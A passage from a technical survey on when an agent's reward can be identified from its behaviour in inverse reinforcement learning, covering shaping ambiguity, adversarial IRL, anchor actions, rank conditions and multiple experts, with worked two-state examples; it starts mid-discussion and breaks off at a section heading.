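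Kang proves that, for the same reward, the two models give the same distribution of recorded states and actions, so no amount of such data can distinguish an agent that likes randomness from one that responds to hidden shocks. If the shocks all had the same non-zero mean, all values would shift by the same constant and the choices would not change.

Rawat and Rust name Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) among the works that showed that choices alone do not determine the reward. They explain the problem through the ratios of choice probabilities,

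lambda × log(pi(a|s)/pi(a'|s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a').

The data determine how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how much of the difference is immediate reward and how much comes later. In the two-state example, x is better than y by log 3 in both states. This difference is all immediate under the action reward and all delayed under the state reward. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity, and Cao and colleagues with stating the result for entropy-regularised decision processes. Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state.

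### The log-probability reward

Setting v to zero gives the simplest compatible reward, lambda log pi(a|s), which contains neither the transition law nor the discount factor. Under this reward every state has a value of zero, so the agent's choice depends only on the immediate reward.

Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator of the reward. It fits any fully mixed policy perfectly, even if the demonstrator was planning far ahead, so a perfect fit to the choices is not evidence that the reward is right.

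Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that fitting a reward of the form lambda log pi is equivalent to behavioural cloning, which fits the action probabilities directly without inferring a reward. Under such a reward, every state has a value of zero, so the terms e_t that separated the maximum-entropy dual from the likelihood vanish, and the two methods agree on any sample, even when transitions are random.

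Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, can arrive at the same function. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from those of an imitator, while the imitator learns to deceive the classifier. The classifier assigns each move a score f and estimates the probability that the move came from the expert as

exp(f)/(exp(f) + pi(a|s)),

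where pi is the imitator's policy. If the imitator has matched the expert, the best possible estimate is 1/2 for every move, so f must equal log pi(a|s). Kang points out that this is no more than the expert's log choice probabilities. Splitting the score into a reward and a potential requires further assumptions.

Cao and colleagues also connect the case of constant v with the path formula of 2008. They conclude that methods based on this formula tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator, one that ignores future rewards. This is true if v is also assumed to be constant, since each action's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward, but it is not true in general. Suppose the agent in the two-state example makes two choices, without discounting, and earns 2 log 3 for each step spent in X. Starting in Y, it earns nothing on the first step whatever it does, so a myopic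 agent would choose each action with probability 1/2. The path formula gives a weight of 9 to each path that goes to X first and a weight of 1 to each path that stays in Y, so the probability of x on the first step is 9/10, as it is for the forward-looking soft-optimal agent.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) treat the log-probability ratios of a trained language model as an implicit reward. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. A penalty of beta times the relative entropy from a reference model pi_0 replaces the entropy bonus. Rewards are not discounted, and v is zero once the response ends. The compatible rewards for adding token a to text s are beta × log(pi(a|s)/pi_0(a|s)) + v(s) − v(s'), where s' is the text with a added. Over a whole response, the v terms cancel except for the value of the prompt. Suppose the trained model gives one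 response a probability of 0.02 where the reference gives 0.01, and gives another response to the same prompt 0.01 where the reference gives 0.02. Under every compatible reward, the first response's total reward is higher by 2 beta log 2, or 1.386 beta. The policy does not determine how a response's total reward divides among its tokens, nor how responses to different prompts compare.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

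A reward may also depend on the next state s', as in R(s, a, s'). The agent chooses its action before it knows s', so only the average of R over next states affects its policy. Such a reward is compatible exactly when this average satisfies the formula for f.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term S'-redistribution for changes in R that leave this average the same for every state and action. Suppose each action in the two-state example fails one time in ten and leads to the other state. A reward of 1 for taking x, whatever happens, has the same average as a reward of 0 when x succeeds and 10 when it fails. An observer therefore cannot tell from the policy in this environment whether the agent dislikes failure or prefers it. The reward for an impossible transition can be any number because it has no effect on the average.

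*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a combined class of all changes to R made by shaping and redistribution, in any order. For a fixed environment and temperature, these are the only changes that keep the policy the same. With n states and k actions, R has n × n × k numbers, and the policy fixes n × (k − 1) of them. In the original two-state example, 6 of the 8 numbers are free. Four are rewards for impossible transitions, such as taking x and arriving in Y, and two are the values v(X) and v(Y).

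### Continuous states and actions

The formula carries over to continuous problems, with integrals in place of sums and probability densities in place of probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the identifiability results to general continuous spaces for finite horizons. Cao and colleagues work out a one-dimensional problem with a quadratic reward, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus noise. The value function is then also quadratic, so the free function v has only three coefficients, one of which just adds a constant to the reward.

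For example, let s be a position and a a movement, so that the next position is s + a plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1. With gamma = 1/2 and lambda = 1, suppose the agent's movement is normally distributed with mean −s/2 and variance 1/2. On average it goes halfway back to zero. Choosing v = 0 gives, apart from a constant, the reward

−(a + s/2)^2,

which penalises any departure from the rule "go halfway back". Choosing v(s) = −s^2 gives

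−(3/4) s^2 − (1/2) a^2,

again apart from a constant. This reward charges the agent for being away from zero and for the effort of moving. The first reward describes an agent that follows a rule for its own sake, and the second describes one that balances two costs. Both predict the same movements in this environment.

The general formula in the paper has a sign error. The coefficient of s should contain gamma × mu_s − 1, not gamma × mu_s + 1, where mu_s is the effect of the current state on the next.

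### States without observations

The characterisation assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state. A soft-optimal agent tries every action, so if every state can be reached from every other, one endless recording contains each action in each state infinitely often. With a finite horizon, the observer needs many recordings.

If the process can never reach a state, the rewards in that state can take any value. Adding an unreachable state Z to the two-state example introduces two rewards, for x and y in Z, and the observer learns nothing about either.

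A reachable state may also be missing from the recordings. The observer can then assume any action probabilities there, which adds k − 1 free numbers to the existing n. Changing the rewards in that state affects nothing elsewhere as long as its value v(s) stays the same. If v(s) changes, the rewards for actions that lead to the state must also change, because the agent considers v(s) when choosing those actions.

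### Unknown temperature, discount factor or beliefs

An observer who doesn't know the temperature lambda can use any positive value for it in the formula, so the scale of the log-probability term becomes one more free number. The exception is a policy that gives every action the same probability in every state. Its log probabilities are all equal, so changing lambda only adds a constant to the reward.

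The policy doesn't determine the discount factor either. For any gamma in [0, 1), the formula produces rewards that fit a fully mixed policy exactly, so choosing the discount factor that fits best cannot work unless something restricts the reward.

The two-state example shows how these quantities trade off. Suppose the reward pays u for each step in X and b for each use of x. Taking x instead of y earns b at once and u one step later, so the observed odds of 3 to 1 imply

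b + gamma × u = lambda × log 3.

An observer who knows gamma and lambda still has one free number in the reward. Even if the observer knows that b is zero, so that only the state matters, the inferred reward in X depends on the assumed gamma and lambda. At temperature lambda = 1, u is 10.986 for gamma = 0.1, 2.197 for gamma = 0.5 and 1.221 for gamma = 0.9. Doubling lambda doubles each of these values. With gamma = 0, no state reward fits the policy, because an agent that ignores the future would choose each action with equal probability.

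According to Rawat and Rust, economists often assume they know the discount factor, though Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that choices can determine it under certain restrictions on the reward. The transition law raises a similar problem because the formula uses the agent's believed probabilities, which may differ from the true ones. If the agent in the example wrongly believes that its actions fail one time in ten, x raises its estimated chance of being in X next by 0.8 instead of 1. With gamma = 1/2, lambda = 1 and b = 0, the reward in X must then be 2.747 instead of 2.197 to produce the same choices. Economists usually rule this out by assuming rational expectations, which means that the agent's beliefs match the true transition law.

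### Actions with zero probability

If the policy never takes action a in state s, log pi(a|s) is minus infinity and the formula gives no finite reward. If the action is only missing from a finite recording, its probability may be low rather than zero. In that case, the data limit how good the action can be but don't determine its reward.

If the demonstrator really never takes the action, the observer needs a model that allows this. An ordinary optimal agent, with no entropy bonus, uses an action only if no other has a higher action value. Its compatible rewards have the form

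f(s, a) = v(s) − gamma × (sum over s' of P(s'|s, a) v(s')) − g(s, a),

where g(s, a) is zero for the actions it uses and zero or more for the rest. The reward of an unused action has an upper limit, but nothing in the behaviour shows how far below the limit it lies.

Tsallis entropy also leads to inequalities, because it lets an agent give zero probability to an action whose disadvantage is large enough. In the two-state example, suppose the agent always takes x and its reward is u in X and 0 in Y. The advantage of x is u/2. Without an entropy bonus, "always x" is optimal whenever u is at least 0. With the Tsallis bonus at temperature 1, the advantage must be at least 1, so u must be at least 2. The behaviour sets no upper limit on u in either case.

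### An experiment with full information

Cao and colleagues tested how the ambiguity affects a numerical search. They generated a random reward and a random transition law for a problem with 10 states and 5 actions, and computed the soft-optimal policy with gamma = 0.95 and lambda = 1. They then supplied the exact policy and transition law to a gradient-based optimiser, which searched for a reward R and a value function v that minimised

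sum over s and a of (pi(a|s) − exp(R(s, a) + gamma × (sum over s' of P(s'|s, a) v(s')) − v(s)))^2.

The search ran from six random starting points, for 2,000 steps each. The loss quickly fell almost to zero, and the learned reward's policy differed from the true policy by only on the order of one part in ten thousand. But the learned rewards and values were wrong. More demonstrations would not have helped, because the optimiser already had the exact policy.

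The loss is zero whenever R(s, a) = log pi(a|s) + v(s) − gamma × (sum over s' of P(s'|s, a) v(s')), which is the formula from the start of this section at temperature 1. There are 60 unknowns (50 rewards and 10 values) but only 50 equations, so any choice of v gives a reward that fits perfectly. Because the loss is zero for all of these rewards, the one that the optimiser finds depends on where it starts.

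## Restricting the reward so that only one remains

A policy determines the reward only up to a free number, v(s), for each state. To single out one reward, the observer has to add a condition that doesn't come from the behaviour. The condition can be a claim about the expert, such as that their reward doesn't depend on the action, which the recorded behaviour might contradict. It can also be a convention, such as setting one action's reward to zero in each state, which is compatible with any behaviour.

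Linear algebra can be used to check whether a restriction is a convention or a claim that behaviour could refute. Every compatible reward has the form lambda log pi(a|s) + v(s) − gamma × (expected v at the next state), which is linear in v. If a restriction consists of linear equations in the reward, substituting this formula turns them into linear equations in v, with the expert's log probabilities as the known terms. If these equations have no solution, the behaviour refutes the restriction. If they have several, the differences between the solutions show which part of the reward is still undetermined. If they have a solution for every possible policy, the restriction is a convention, so a perfect fit is no evidence for it.

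### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the observer assumes that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. The formula must then give the same number for every action in a state. Comparing each action a with a reference action a0 gives

lambda × log(pi(a|s)/pi(a0|s)) = gamma × (sum over s' of (P(s'|s, a) − P(s'|s, a0)) v(s')).

Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward explains the policy if and only if some v solves this equation for every state and action. Under such a reward, all actions in a state give the same immediate reward, so the expert can prefer one only because of the states it leads to.

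In the two-state example, x leads to X and y leads to Y, so the equation in either state is

log 3 = 1/2 × (v(X) − v(Y)).

Hence v(X) − v(Y) = 2 log 3. Substituting this into the formula gives a reward that is 2 log 3 higher in X than in Y, which matches the reward that generated the behaviour up to an additive constant. No state-only restriction can determine that constant, because adding the same number to every state's reward leaves the reward state-only.

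Now suppose the expert takes x with probability 3/4 in X but 1/2 in Y. The equation for X still gives a difference of 2 log 3, but the equation for Y gives 0, so no state-only reward fits this expert. Many action-dependent rewards do.

With n states and k actions, there are n × (k − 1) equations in at most n − 1 independent differences of v. If there are at least two actions, the equations outnumber the differences, so the assumption can be refuted. The numerical experiment described earlier has 10 states and 5 actions, which gives 40 equations in at most 9 independent differences, so a policy must satisfy at least 31 independent conditions to be consistent with the assumption.

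Passing these checks does not prove the assumption true. In the two-state example, an expert who receives log 3 for taking x passes the only check available, and so does one who receives log 3 on each arrival in X. The second case matters in practice because the observer must decide whether the agent receives a state's reward on arrival or one step later, when it acts there. Assuming the reward comes on arrival moves every reward one step earlier, so the inferred amounts are multiplied by gamma, which here reduces 2 log 3 to log 3.

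In continuous problems the test can be very strict. Take the agent from the previous section, whose next position is its current position plus its movement plus noise, and which goes on average halfway back to zero. For linear-quadratic problems like this one, Cao and colleagues give a formula for the only slope that a state-only quadratic reward allows. Here that slope takes the agent all the way back on average, since stopping halfway makes sense only if the reward penalizes movement. An agent that did go all the way back, with the same variance of 1/2, would have the reward −2s^2, up to an additive constant.

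### When the state-only reward is unique

A solution v may not be unique. The difference w between two solutions satisfies the equation with zero on the left, which means that in each state every action leads to the same expected value of w. Constant functions always have this property. Cao and colleagues show that the state-only reward is identified up to a constant if and only if no other function has it. They state this result for any discount factor from 0 upwards, but gamma has to be positive, because at gamma = 0 the equations no longer contain v and a state-only reward cannot be inferred from the choices.

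Like the rank test for features, this condition depends only on the transition law. The check uses a matrix with one row for each pair of a state s and an action a other than a0. Each row contains the differences P(s'|s, a) − P(s'|s, a0) for every next state s'. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank n − 1, where n is the number of states. In the two-state example both rows are (1, −1), so the rank is n − 1 = 1.

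A matrix can have the right rank and still magnify small errors. Suppose each action in the two-state example fails 45% of the time and leads to the other state. Choosing x instead of y then raises the chance of X by only 0.1, and the expert takes x with probability 0.527. The observer divides the log odds by 0.05 to get the reward gap, so an error of 0.01 in the log odds becomes an error of 0.2 in the reward. For this reason, Cao and colleagues suggest checking the singular values of such systems, excluding the zero that corresponds to the constants.

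### Linked states

When transitions are deterministic, a graph of the states can replace the rank calculation. Two states are linked if some state has one action leading to the first and another leading to the second, or if a chain of such links connects them. Since all the actions in a state must lead to the same value of w, linked states have the same w. If all states are linked, w is constant and the reward is identified up to a constant. If the states fall into separate groups, w can take a different value in each group, so the reward is not identified up to a constant.

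Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with a grid coloured like a checkerboard, on which every action moves the agent to an adjacent cell, which is always of the other colour. Cells of the same colour are linked to each other, but no white cell is linked to a black one.

Raising the reward of every white cell by 1 and lowering that of every black cell by gamma doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The colours alternate whatever moves the agent makes, so the change adds 1 to its total discounted reward if it starts on white and nothing if it starts on black. The observer can still learn how rewards compare among cells of the same colour, but not the offset between the two colours.

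A "stay" action fixes this, because from a white cell the agent can then either stay or move to a black neighbour. One cell where the agent can stay is enough to link the two colours, so a grid where an agent that bumps into a wall stays in place already meets the condition. The offset between the colours then depends entirely on the choices made in such cells.

The reward is also not unique if the process can start in a state but never enter it later. Suppose every run of the two-state example begins in an extra state and never returns to it. From there, x and y lead to X and Y as usual. The value of the extra state appears in none of the equations. Its reward can be any number, because the agent collects it exactly once whatever actions it takes.

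With random transitions, links between states are no longer enough. Suppose that in each of three states, A, B and C, one action leads to A or C with equal chances and the other leads to B. Any state can follow any other, so all three are linked. But adding 1 to the reward in A and subtracting 1 from the reward in C doesn't change the policy, because the agent cannot make A more likely than C.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) gave a condition based on linked states for their adversarial method, which the next subsection describes. Cao and colleagues object that the condition does not state precisely what role the choice of actions plays, and that on some readings it is too weak. Their simplest counterexample is a process with a single action and every transition possible. All its states are linked, but the agent has no choices, so its behavior reveals nothing about the reward. In their corrected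 version, linked states are necessary and sufficient if transitions are deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state distributions as it has possible next states.

The three-state problem fails this requirement because it has two actions and three possible next states. But the requirement is stricter than necessary, since equations from different states can be combined. If one action in B always led to A and the other always led to B, with the transitions from A and C unchanged, the matrix would have rank 2 and the reward would be identified, even though A and C still have too few actions. When transitions are random, it is better to compute the rank than to rely on this requirement.

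### The adversarial method

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, introduced earlier, trains a classifier whose score for a move equals, at the optimum, the expert's log probability of the action. To extract a reward from the score, Fu and colleagues build it from two neural networks, g and h:

f(s, s') = g(s) + gamma × h(s') − h(s).

The function g is meant to become the reward, and h to absorb the shaping. With temperature 1, deterministic transitions and a true reward r(s), the expert's log probability is r(s) + gamma × V(s') − V(s), where V is the soft-optimal value. This has the same form as the score, so g = r and h = V is one solution. In the two-state example, this solution scores taking x in Y as 0 + 4.970/2 − 2.773 = −0.288, which is log(3/4).

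To find the other solutions, write D for h − V and e for g − r. The score is correct for every possible move when

e(s) − D(s) + gamma × D(s') = 0.

The first two terms depend only on s, so all the next states of s must have the same D. If all states are linked, D is a constant c. Then e is also constant, equal to (1 − gamma) × c, and g is the true reward plus a constant. Gleave and Toyer and Kang both give proofs along these lines. They need the following assumptions:

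- the true reward depends only on the state;
- so do both networks, g and h;
- transitions are deterministic and gamma is positive;
- all states are linked;
- training reaches the exact optimum.

If g may also depend on the action, the full ambiguity returns. In the two-state example, setting h = 0 and g to log(3/4) for x and log(1/4) for y gives the same scores, as does any other h with a matching g. The separation therefore comes entirely from the state-only assumption, not from the adversarial training.

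When transitions are random, the score may be unable to reach the optimum. Suppose each action in the two-state example fails one time in ten. The expert then takes x with probability 0.707. Either action can lead from Y to X, so f(Y, X) would have to equal both log 0.707 = −0.347 and log 0.293 = −1.226.

Kang examines a 2024 repair by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces h(s') with its average over next states under a learned transition model. The score can then match the expert's log probabilities, up to errors in the model. But the repair doesn't by itself make the reward unique, because the rank condition must still hold. It holds in the two-state example with failing actions, where dividing the log odds, 0.879, by 0.5 × 0.8 gives the correct gap of 2.197. In the problem with states A, B and C, the repaired method would fit perfectly and still leave A and C undetermined.

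The assumption about training is the hardest to verify. Gleave and Toyer warn that the method has no general guarantee of reaching a global optimum. They also could not determine whether standard benchmarks, such as Atari games and simulated robots, satisfy the linking condition. A reward from this method that transfers well to a new task may be right, but the theorem gives no reason to believe so unless someone has checked its conditions.

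An observer who knows the transition law gains little from the adversarial method. The observer can get the same answer by estimating the policy directly and solving the linear equations, which also shows immediately whether a state-only reward exists. The adversarial method is useful when the state space is too large for this direct calculation or the transition law is unknown.

### A fixed horizon and a constant reward

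An expert who acts for a known number of steps, T, usually changes policy as the end approaches. If the reward stays the same over time, these changes give information about it that a stationary policy cannot.

Suppose the expert in the two-state example makes two choices, and nothing afterwards has any value. Under a reward of 2 log 3 for each step in X, it takes x with probability 3/4 at the first choice and 1/2 at the second, as the earlier backward calculation showed. Under a reward of log 3 for taking x, it takes x with probability 3/4 both times. Recordings of the two choices can therefore distinguish these rewards, although recordings of an expert that keeps choosing forever cannot.

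The last choice isolates immediate reward because the observer knows what follows it. Let g(s) now stand for the known reward for ending in state s, and v(s) for the value of s with one choice left. Then

f(s, a) = v(s) + lambda log pi_last(a|s) − gamma × (sum over s' of P(s'|s, a) g(s')),

where pi_last is the policy at the last step. As before, one number per state is unknown. The earlier choices supply more equations. When transitions are deterministic, adding up the soft Bellman equation along a path that starts in s_0 gives

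v(s_0) + gamma v(s_1) + ... + gamma^(T−1) v(s_{T−1}) = (value of starting in s_0) + (known terms).

Each coefficient is the discounted number of times the path visits the corresponding state, so paths with different visit counts give different equations for v.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this case for deterministic transitions and no final reward. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions and any known final reward, using two conditions. *Full access* requires that the process, starting from the given state, can be in any state at the last choice, because otherwise the observer would not know pi_last in every state. *Full action-rank* requires that the vectors of expected discounted visits, one for each sequence of actions, span all n dimensions. If both conditions hold, the reward is identified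 up to a constant, even if it depends on the action. If access is full but the rank is not, several rewards remain.

They illustrate this with three states and no discounting. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. Starting in A with a horizon of 7, it can follow these paths, among others:

| Path | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C B A C B A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
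| A B A C B A B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A B A C B A C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A B A B A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The paths end in all three states, so access is full. The visit counts have rank 3, so the reward is identified up to a constant. The horizon of 7 comes from a general bound. If the starting state lies on two cycles whose lengths have no common factor, and every state can be reached from it in at most d moves, then any horizon of at least d plus the product of the two lengths is enough. Here d is 1 and the cycle lengths are 2 and 3, so the bound is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7.

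The bound is sufficient but not tight, since a horizon of 5 works in this example. A horizon of 4 does not, because the possible paths are A B A B, A B A C and A C B A, and each visits A twice. The agent collects the reward in A equally often whatever it does, so its choices reveal nothing about that reward. With a discount factor below 1, a horizon of 4 is enough, because the second visit to A comes later on the third path and is discounted more.

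With an infinite horizon, this environment would not identify even a state-only reward. Every visit to B leads straight to A, and A can be entered only from B. Raising the reward in A by 1 and lowering the reward in B by gamma therefore cancel out, except for the first visit to A. With a fixed horizon, they do not cancel if the episode ends just after a visit to B.

On the checkerboard, however, a fixed horizon does not help. The starting cell and the number of steps taken determine the colour of the current cell, even at the last step, so access is never full. Adding a "stay" action in the starting cell fixes this too, and any horizon at least one step longer than the distance to the farthest cell is then enough.

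An observer can test the assumption of a constant reward only by seeing enough of the behaviour. In the two-choice example, if the process always starts in Y, the observer sees the odds in Y at the first choice and the odds in both states at the second. These three numbers determine the three differences among the four rewards, so no data are left to test the assumption. If some runs start in X, the observer can also compare how the log odds change between the two choices in each state. Under a constant reward, the change must be the same in X as in Y, because it equals gamma × (v(X) − v(Y)) in both.

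The final reward matters as much as the constant one. Suppose the expert expects to continue after the recording stops, so that ending in X is worth 4.970 and ending in Y 2.773, the values for the endless problem. It then takes x with probability 3/4 at both choices. An observer who assumes that nothing has value after the second choice will conclude that the expert earns log 3 for taking x and doesn't care about being in X. That conclusion fits the data exactly but is wrong. The method suits recordings that end at the expert's real deadline, not ones cut to a convenient length.

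### Fixing the reward of one action

If the observer knows the reward of one action in each state, as economists usually assume, everything else follows. Kang gives a short proof, after Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Write a_s for this action, the anchor, in state s. Setting its reward to zero, the most common choice, in the formula for compatible rewards leaves

V(s) = gamma × (sum over s' of P(s'|s, a_s) V(s')) − lambda log pi(a_s|s).

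This is an ordinary Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action a_s and receives −lambda log pi(a_s|s) at each step. The right-hand side is a contraction in V, so V is unique. The formula then determines the reward of every other action, leaving no free constant.

The equation has a solution for any policy that gives every action positive probability, whatever the expert's true reward is. The anchor is therefore a convention unless the observer has outside evidence for it. Kang calls it a normalisation, not a restriction, and says that it fixes the location of the reward without limiting the preferences the model can represent. This is correct as a description of behaviour in one environment, but the "location" is one number for each state rather than a single overall constant, so the anchor also determines how the rewards of different states compare.

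The two-state example shows how much the choice of anchor can matter. Setting the reward for y to zero in both states gives x a reward of log 3. Setting the reward for x to zero instead gives y a reward of −log 3, which is the same reward function apart from a constant. The anchor may also differ between states. If moving to the other state has zero reward, staying in X has a reward of 0.732 and staying in Y has a reward of −0.732. All three reward functions fit the expert's behaviour perfectly, but none is the one that generated it, which gave a reward of 2 log 3 for being in X.

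The anchor is more than a convention when the observer knows the anchor action's payoff. In Rust's 1987 study of when a bus depot replaces engines, the anchor is engine replacement, and the cost of a new engine is part of the model. An exit action that ends the process with a known payoff of zero is especially convenient. It has no future value, so V(s) = −lambda log pi(exit|s). If the expert exits with probability 0.1 at temperature lambda = 1, the state's value is 2.303.

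Once one action's reward is known in each state, the choices determine every other reward, so any further claim about the rewards can be tested. Suppose someone claims that y has zero reward in both states and that x has zero reward in X. If y has zero reward in both states, the choices imply that x has a reward of log 3 in X, which contradicts the claim.

An anchor, unlike the state-only assumption, works with random transitions, on checkerboards and with rewards that depend on the action. It can also be combined with the adversarial method. Kang notes that when transitions are deterministic, the method's score and a known anchor payoff are enough to recover the whole reward.

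### Choosing the smallest reward

If the observer has neither a known payoff nor a reason to assume a state-only reward, the observer can still use a formula to choose one compatible reward. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose the one with the smallest mean square, weighting each state and action by how often the expert visits it in the long run. For any nonzero v, the shaping term has a root-mean-square size at least 1 − gamma times that of v, so the mean square is strictly convex in v and its minimum is unique. Since constants are among the permitted changes, the chosen reward averages zero along the expert's path.

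In the two-state example, every compatible reward pays u for being in X and log 3 − u/2 for taking x, plus a constant. The expert is in X three quarters of the time and takes x three quarters of the time, independently of each other, so the smallest possible mean square for a given u is

3/16 × (u^2 + (log 3 − u/2)^2).

This is lowest at u = 0.4 × log 3, or 0.439, which leaves 0.879 for taking x. The rule spreads the explanation over the state and the action because two moderate rewards have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. For the same behaviour, the various choices give:

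| Choice | x in X | y in X | x in Y | y in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-only, with Y at zero | 2.197 | 2.197 | 0 | 0 |
| y pays zero | 1.099 | 0 | 1.099 | 0 |
| Moving pays zero | 0.732 | 0 | 0 | −0.732 |
| Smallest mean square | 0.330 | −0.549 | −0.110 | −0.989 |

Belomestny and colleagues state that their rule selects a canonical representative and does not remove the ambiguity. The rule returns an answer for every fully mixed policy, so no behaviour could refute it. The 0.439 does not measure how much the expert likes X. The rule is useful because it gives estimation a definite target, so one can ask how quickly an estimate approaches that target as data accumulate.

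Cao and colleagues suggest a different use of least squares when no state-only reward fits but the rank condition holds. They choose v to satisfy the state-only equations as nearly as possible, rather than to make the reward small. In a sense, this makes the reward depend as little as possible on the action. For the original expert, it returns the state-only reward exactly. For the expert who takes x with probability 3/4 in X and 1/2 in Y, the equations require 1/2 × (v(X) − v(Y)) to equal both 1.099 and 0, and the least-squares value is 0.549. The resulting reward still reproduces the policy exactly, but the reward for x is 0.549 higher than for y in X and 0.549 lower in Y. These differences measure how far the expert is from having a state-only reward, so they should be reported with the result.

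## Combining experts with different discounts or environments

An observer can study a second expert instead of restricting the reward, if that expert has the same reward but a different discount factor or transition law. A different discount factor changes the weight on future reward, so comparing the two experts separates immediate from future reward, which is impossible from one expert's choices alone.

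In the two-state example, the reward is again u for each step in X and b for each use of x. At temperature 1, the log odds of x are b + gamma × u in both states. The original expert, with gamma = 1/2, takes x with probability 3/4, so b + u/2 = log 3. A second expert has gamma = 0.9. Under the state reward (u = 2 log 3, b = 0), its log odds are 1.978, so it takes x with probability 0.878. Under the action reward (u = 0, b = log 3), the probability is 0.75, because the reward for taking x is immediate and discounting doesn't affect it. If the observed probability is 0.878, subtracting the first expert's equation from the second's gives 0.4u = 0.879, so u = 2.197 and b = 0.

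### A linear system in two value functions

The formula for compatible rewards applies to each expert separately. Let pi_1, V_1, gamma_1 and P_1 be the first expert's policy, value function, discount factor and transition law, and use the subscript 2 for the second expert. If the reward and the temperature are the same for both, subtracting the two formulas gives

lambda × log(pi_1(a|s)/pi_2(a|s)) = [V_2(s) − gamma_2 × (sum over s' of P_2(s'|s, a) V_2(s'))] − [V_1(s) − gamma_1 × (sum over s' of P_1(s'|s, a) V_1(s'))].

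The observer knows the left side. With n states and k actions, these are n × k linear equations in 2n unknown values, and either value function then determines the reward. (The equation as Cao and colleagues print it has the first expert's value function in both sums, which is a misprint.)

Whether the solution is unique depends on the functions w_1 and w_2 that satisfy

w_1(s) − gamma_1 × (sum over s' of P_1(s'|s, a) w_1(s')) = w_2(s) − gamma_2 × (sum over s' of P_2(s'|s, a) w_2(s'))

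for every state and action. Cao and colleagues call the pair of decision problems *value-distinguishing* if this equation forces at least one of the two functions to be constant. Each side is a change to the reward that leaves one expert's policy as it was, so a solution is a change that neither expert's behaviour can reveal. They prove that if the pair is value-distinguishing, the two policies either have no reward in common or determine it up to a constant.

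In the example, the reward changes that leave the first expert's behaviour unchanged add c for each step in X and −c/2 for each use of x, apart from a constant. For the second expert, the amounts are c and −0.9c. The two sets of changes agree only when c is zero, so the pair of experts is value-distinguishing.

The data can contradict the assumption that the experts share a reward, because some pairs of policies have no common reward. In the two-state example, future value adds the same amount to the log odds of x in both states, so the log odds in X minus the log odds in Y must be the same for both experts. If the second expert took x with probability 0.878 in Y but 0.75 in X, no single reward would explain both. In general, a value-distinguishing pair must satisfy n × k − 2n + 1 such conditions to have a common reward, or 31 with 10 states and 5 actions.

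### The rank test

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the definition with an equivalent condition that is easier to check. The matrix of the linear system must have rank 2n − 1, one less than its number of columns, since adding a constant to the reward never changes either policy. They also prove that the condition is necessary. For the experts with discount factors 1/2 and 0.9, the matrix is:

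| State, action | V_1(X) | V_1(Y) | V_2(X) | V_2(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, x | 1/2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| X, y | 1 | −1/2 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Y, x | −1/2 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |
| Y, y | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.1 |

Its rank is 3, as required. Reversing the signs in the first two columns, as the linear system does, leaves the rank unchanged. The whole procedure is as follows:

1. For each state and action, write a row with 1 in the state's own column minus gamma_1 × P_1(s'|s, a) in the column of each next state s'. Do the same for the second expert in a second block of columns.
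2. Compute the singular values. One is always zero because of the constant. If the second smallest is also zero, the two experts do not identify the reward.
3. Otherwise, reverse the signs of the first block and solve for V_1 and V_2 by least squares, setting V_1 to zero in one state.
4. Look at the residuals. If they are larger than estimation error can explain, the experts do not share a reward, or an assumed discount factor, temperature or transition law is wrong.
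5. Put V_1 into the formula for compatible rewards.

The published algorithm is similar but has two mistakes. It inverts a matrix that the constant always makes singular, so it needs a pseudo-inverse, and its last step reverses the signs of the value terms. In the example, the reversed signs would give a reward of −2.197 for each step in X and 2.197 for taking x. This reward still fits the first expert, but it predicts that the second takes x with probability 0.555 instead of 0.878.

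For three experts, the required rank is 3n − 1. Each further expert adds n columns and n × k rows, which compare that expert with the first.

### Pairs that differ but still fail

Two environments can differ in both discount factor and transition law without being value-distinguishing. Suppose the second expert has gamma = 0.625 and acts where each action fails one time in ten and leads to the other state. Taking x then raises the chance of being in X by only 0.8, and 0.625 × 0.8 = 1/2. The higher discount factor exactly offsets the less reliable actions, so the log odds of x are again b + u/2, and this expert behaves exactly like the first under every reward of this form. The matrix has rank 2, and only a third expert, such as the one with gamma = 0.9 in the original environment, would distinguish between the rewards that fit both.

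Rolland and colleagues show that if the experts share an environment and differ only in discount factor, the condition reduces to the one in the previous section for a single expert and a state-only reward, which is that the differences between the actions' transition probabilities must have rank n − 1. A second discount factor can therefore replace the assumption that the reward ignores actions, but it does not help where that assumption would also have failed to identify the reward. On the checkerboard grid without a "stay" action, for example, experts who differ only in discount factor cannot reveal the offset between the two colours.

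A more common obstacle is an exogenous variable, a part of the state that evolves by itself, such as the weather or customer demand. Adding a bonus to every reward on rainy days doesn't change an expert's choices, because no action affects how often it rains. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward then can't be identified from any number of experts, even if the weather follows different laws in their environments.

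### Why two discounts suffice in linear-quadratic problems

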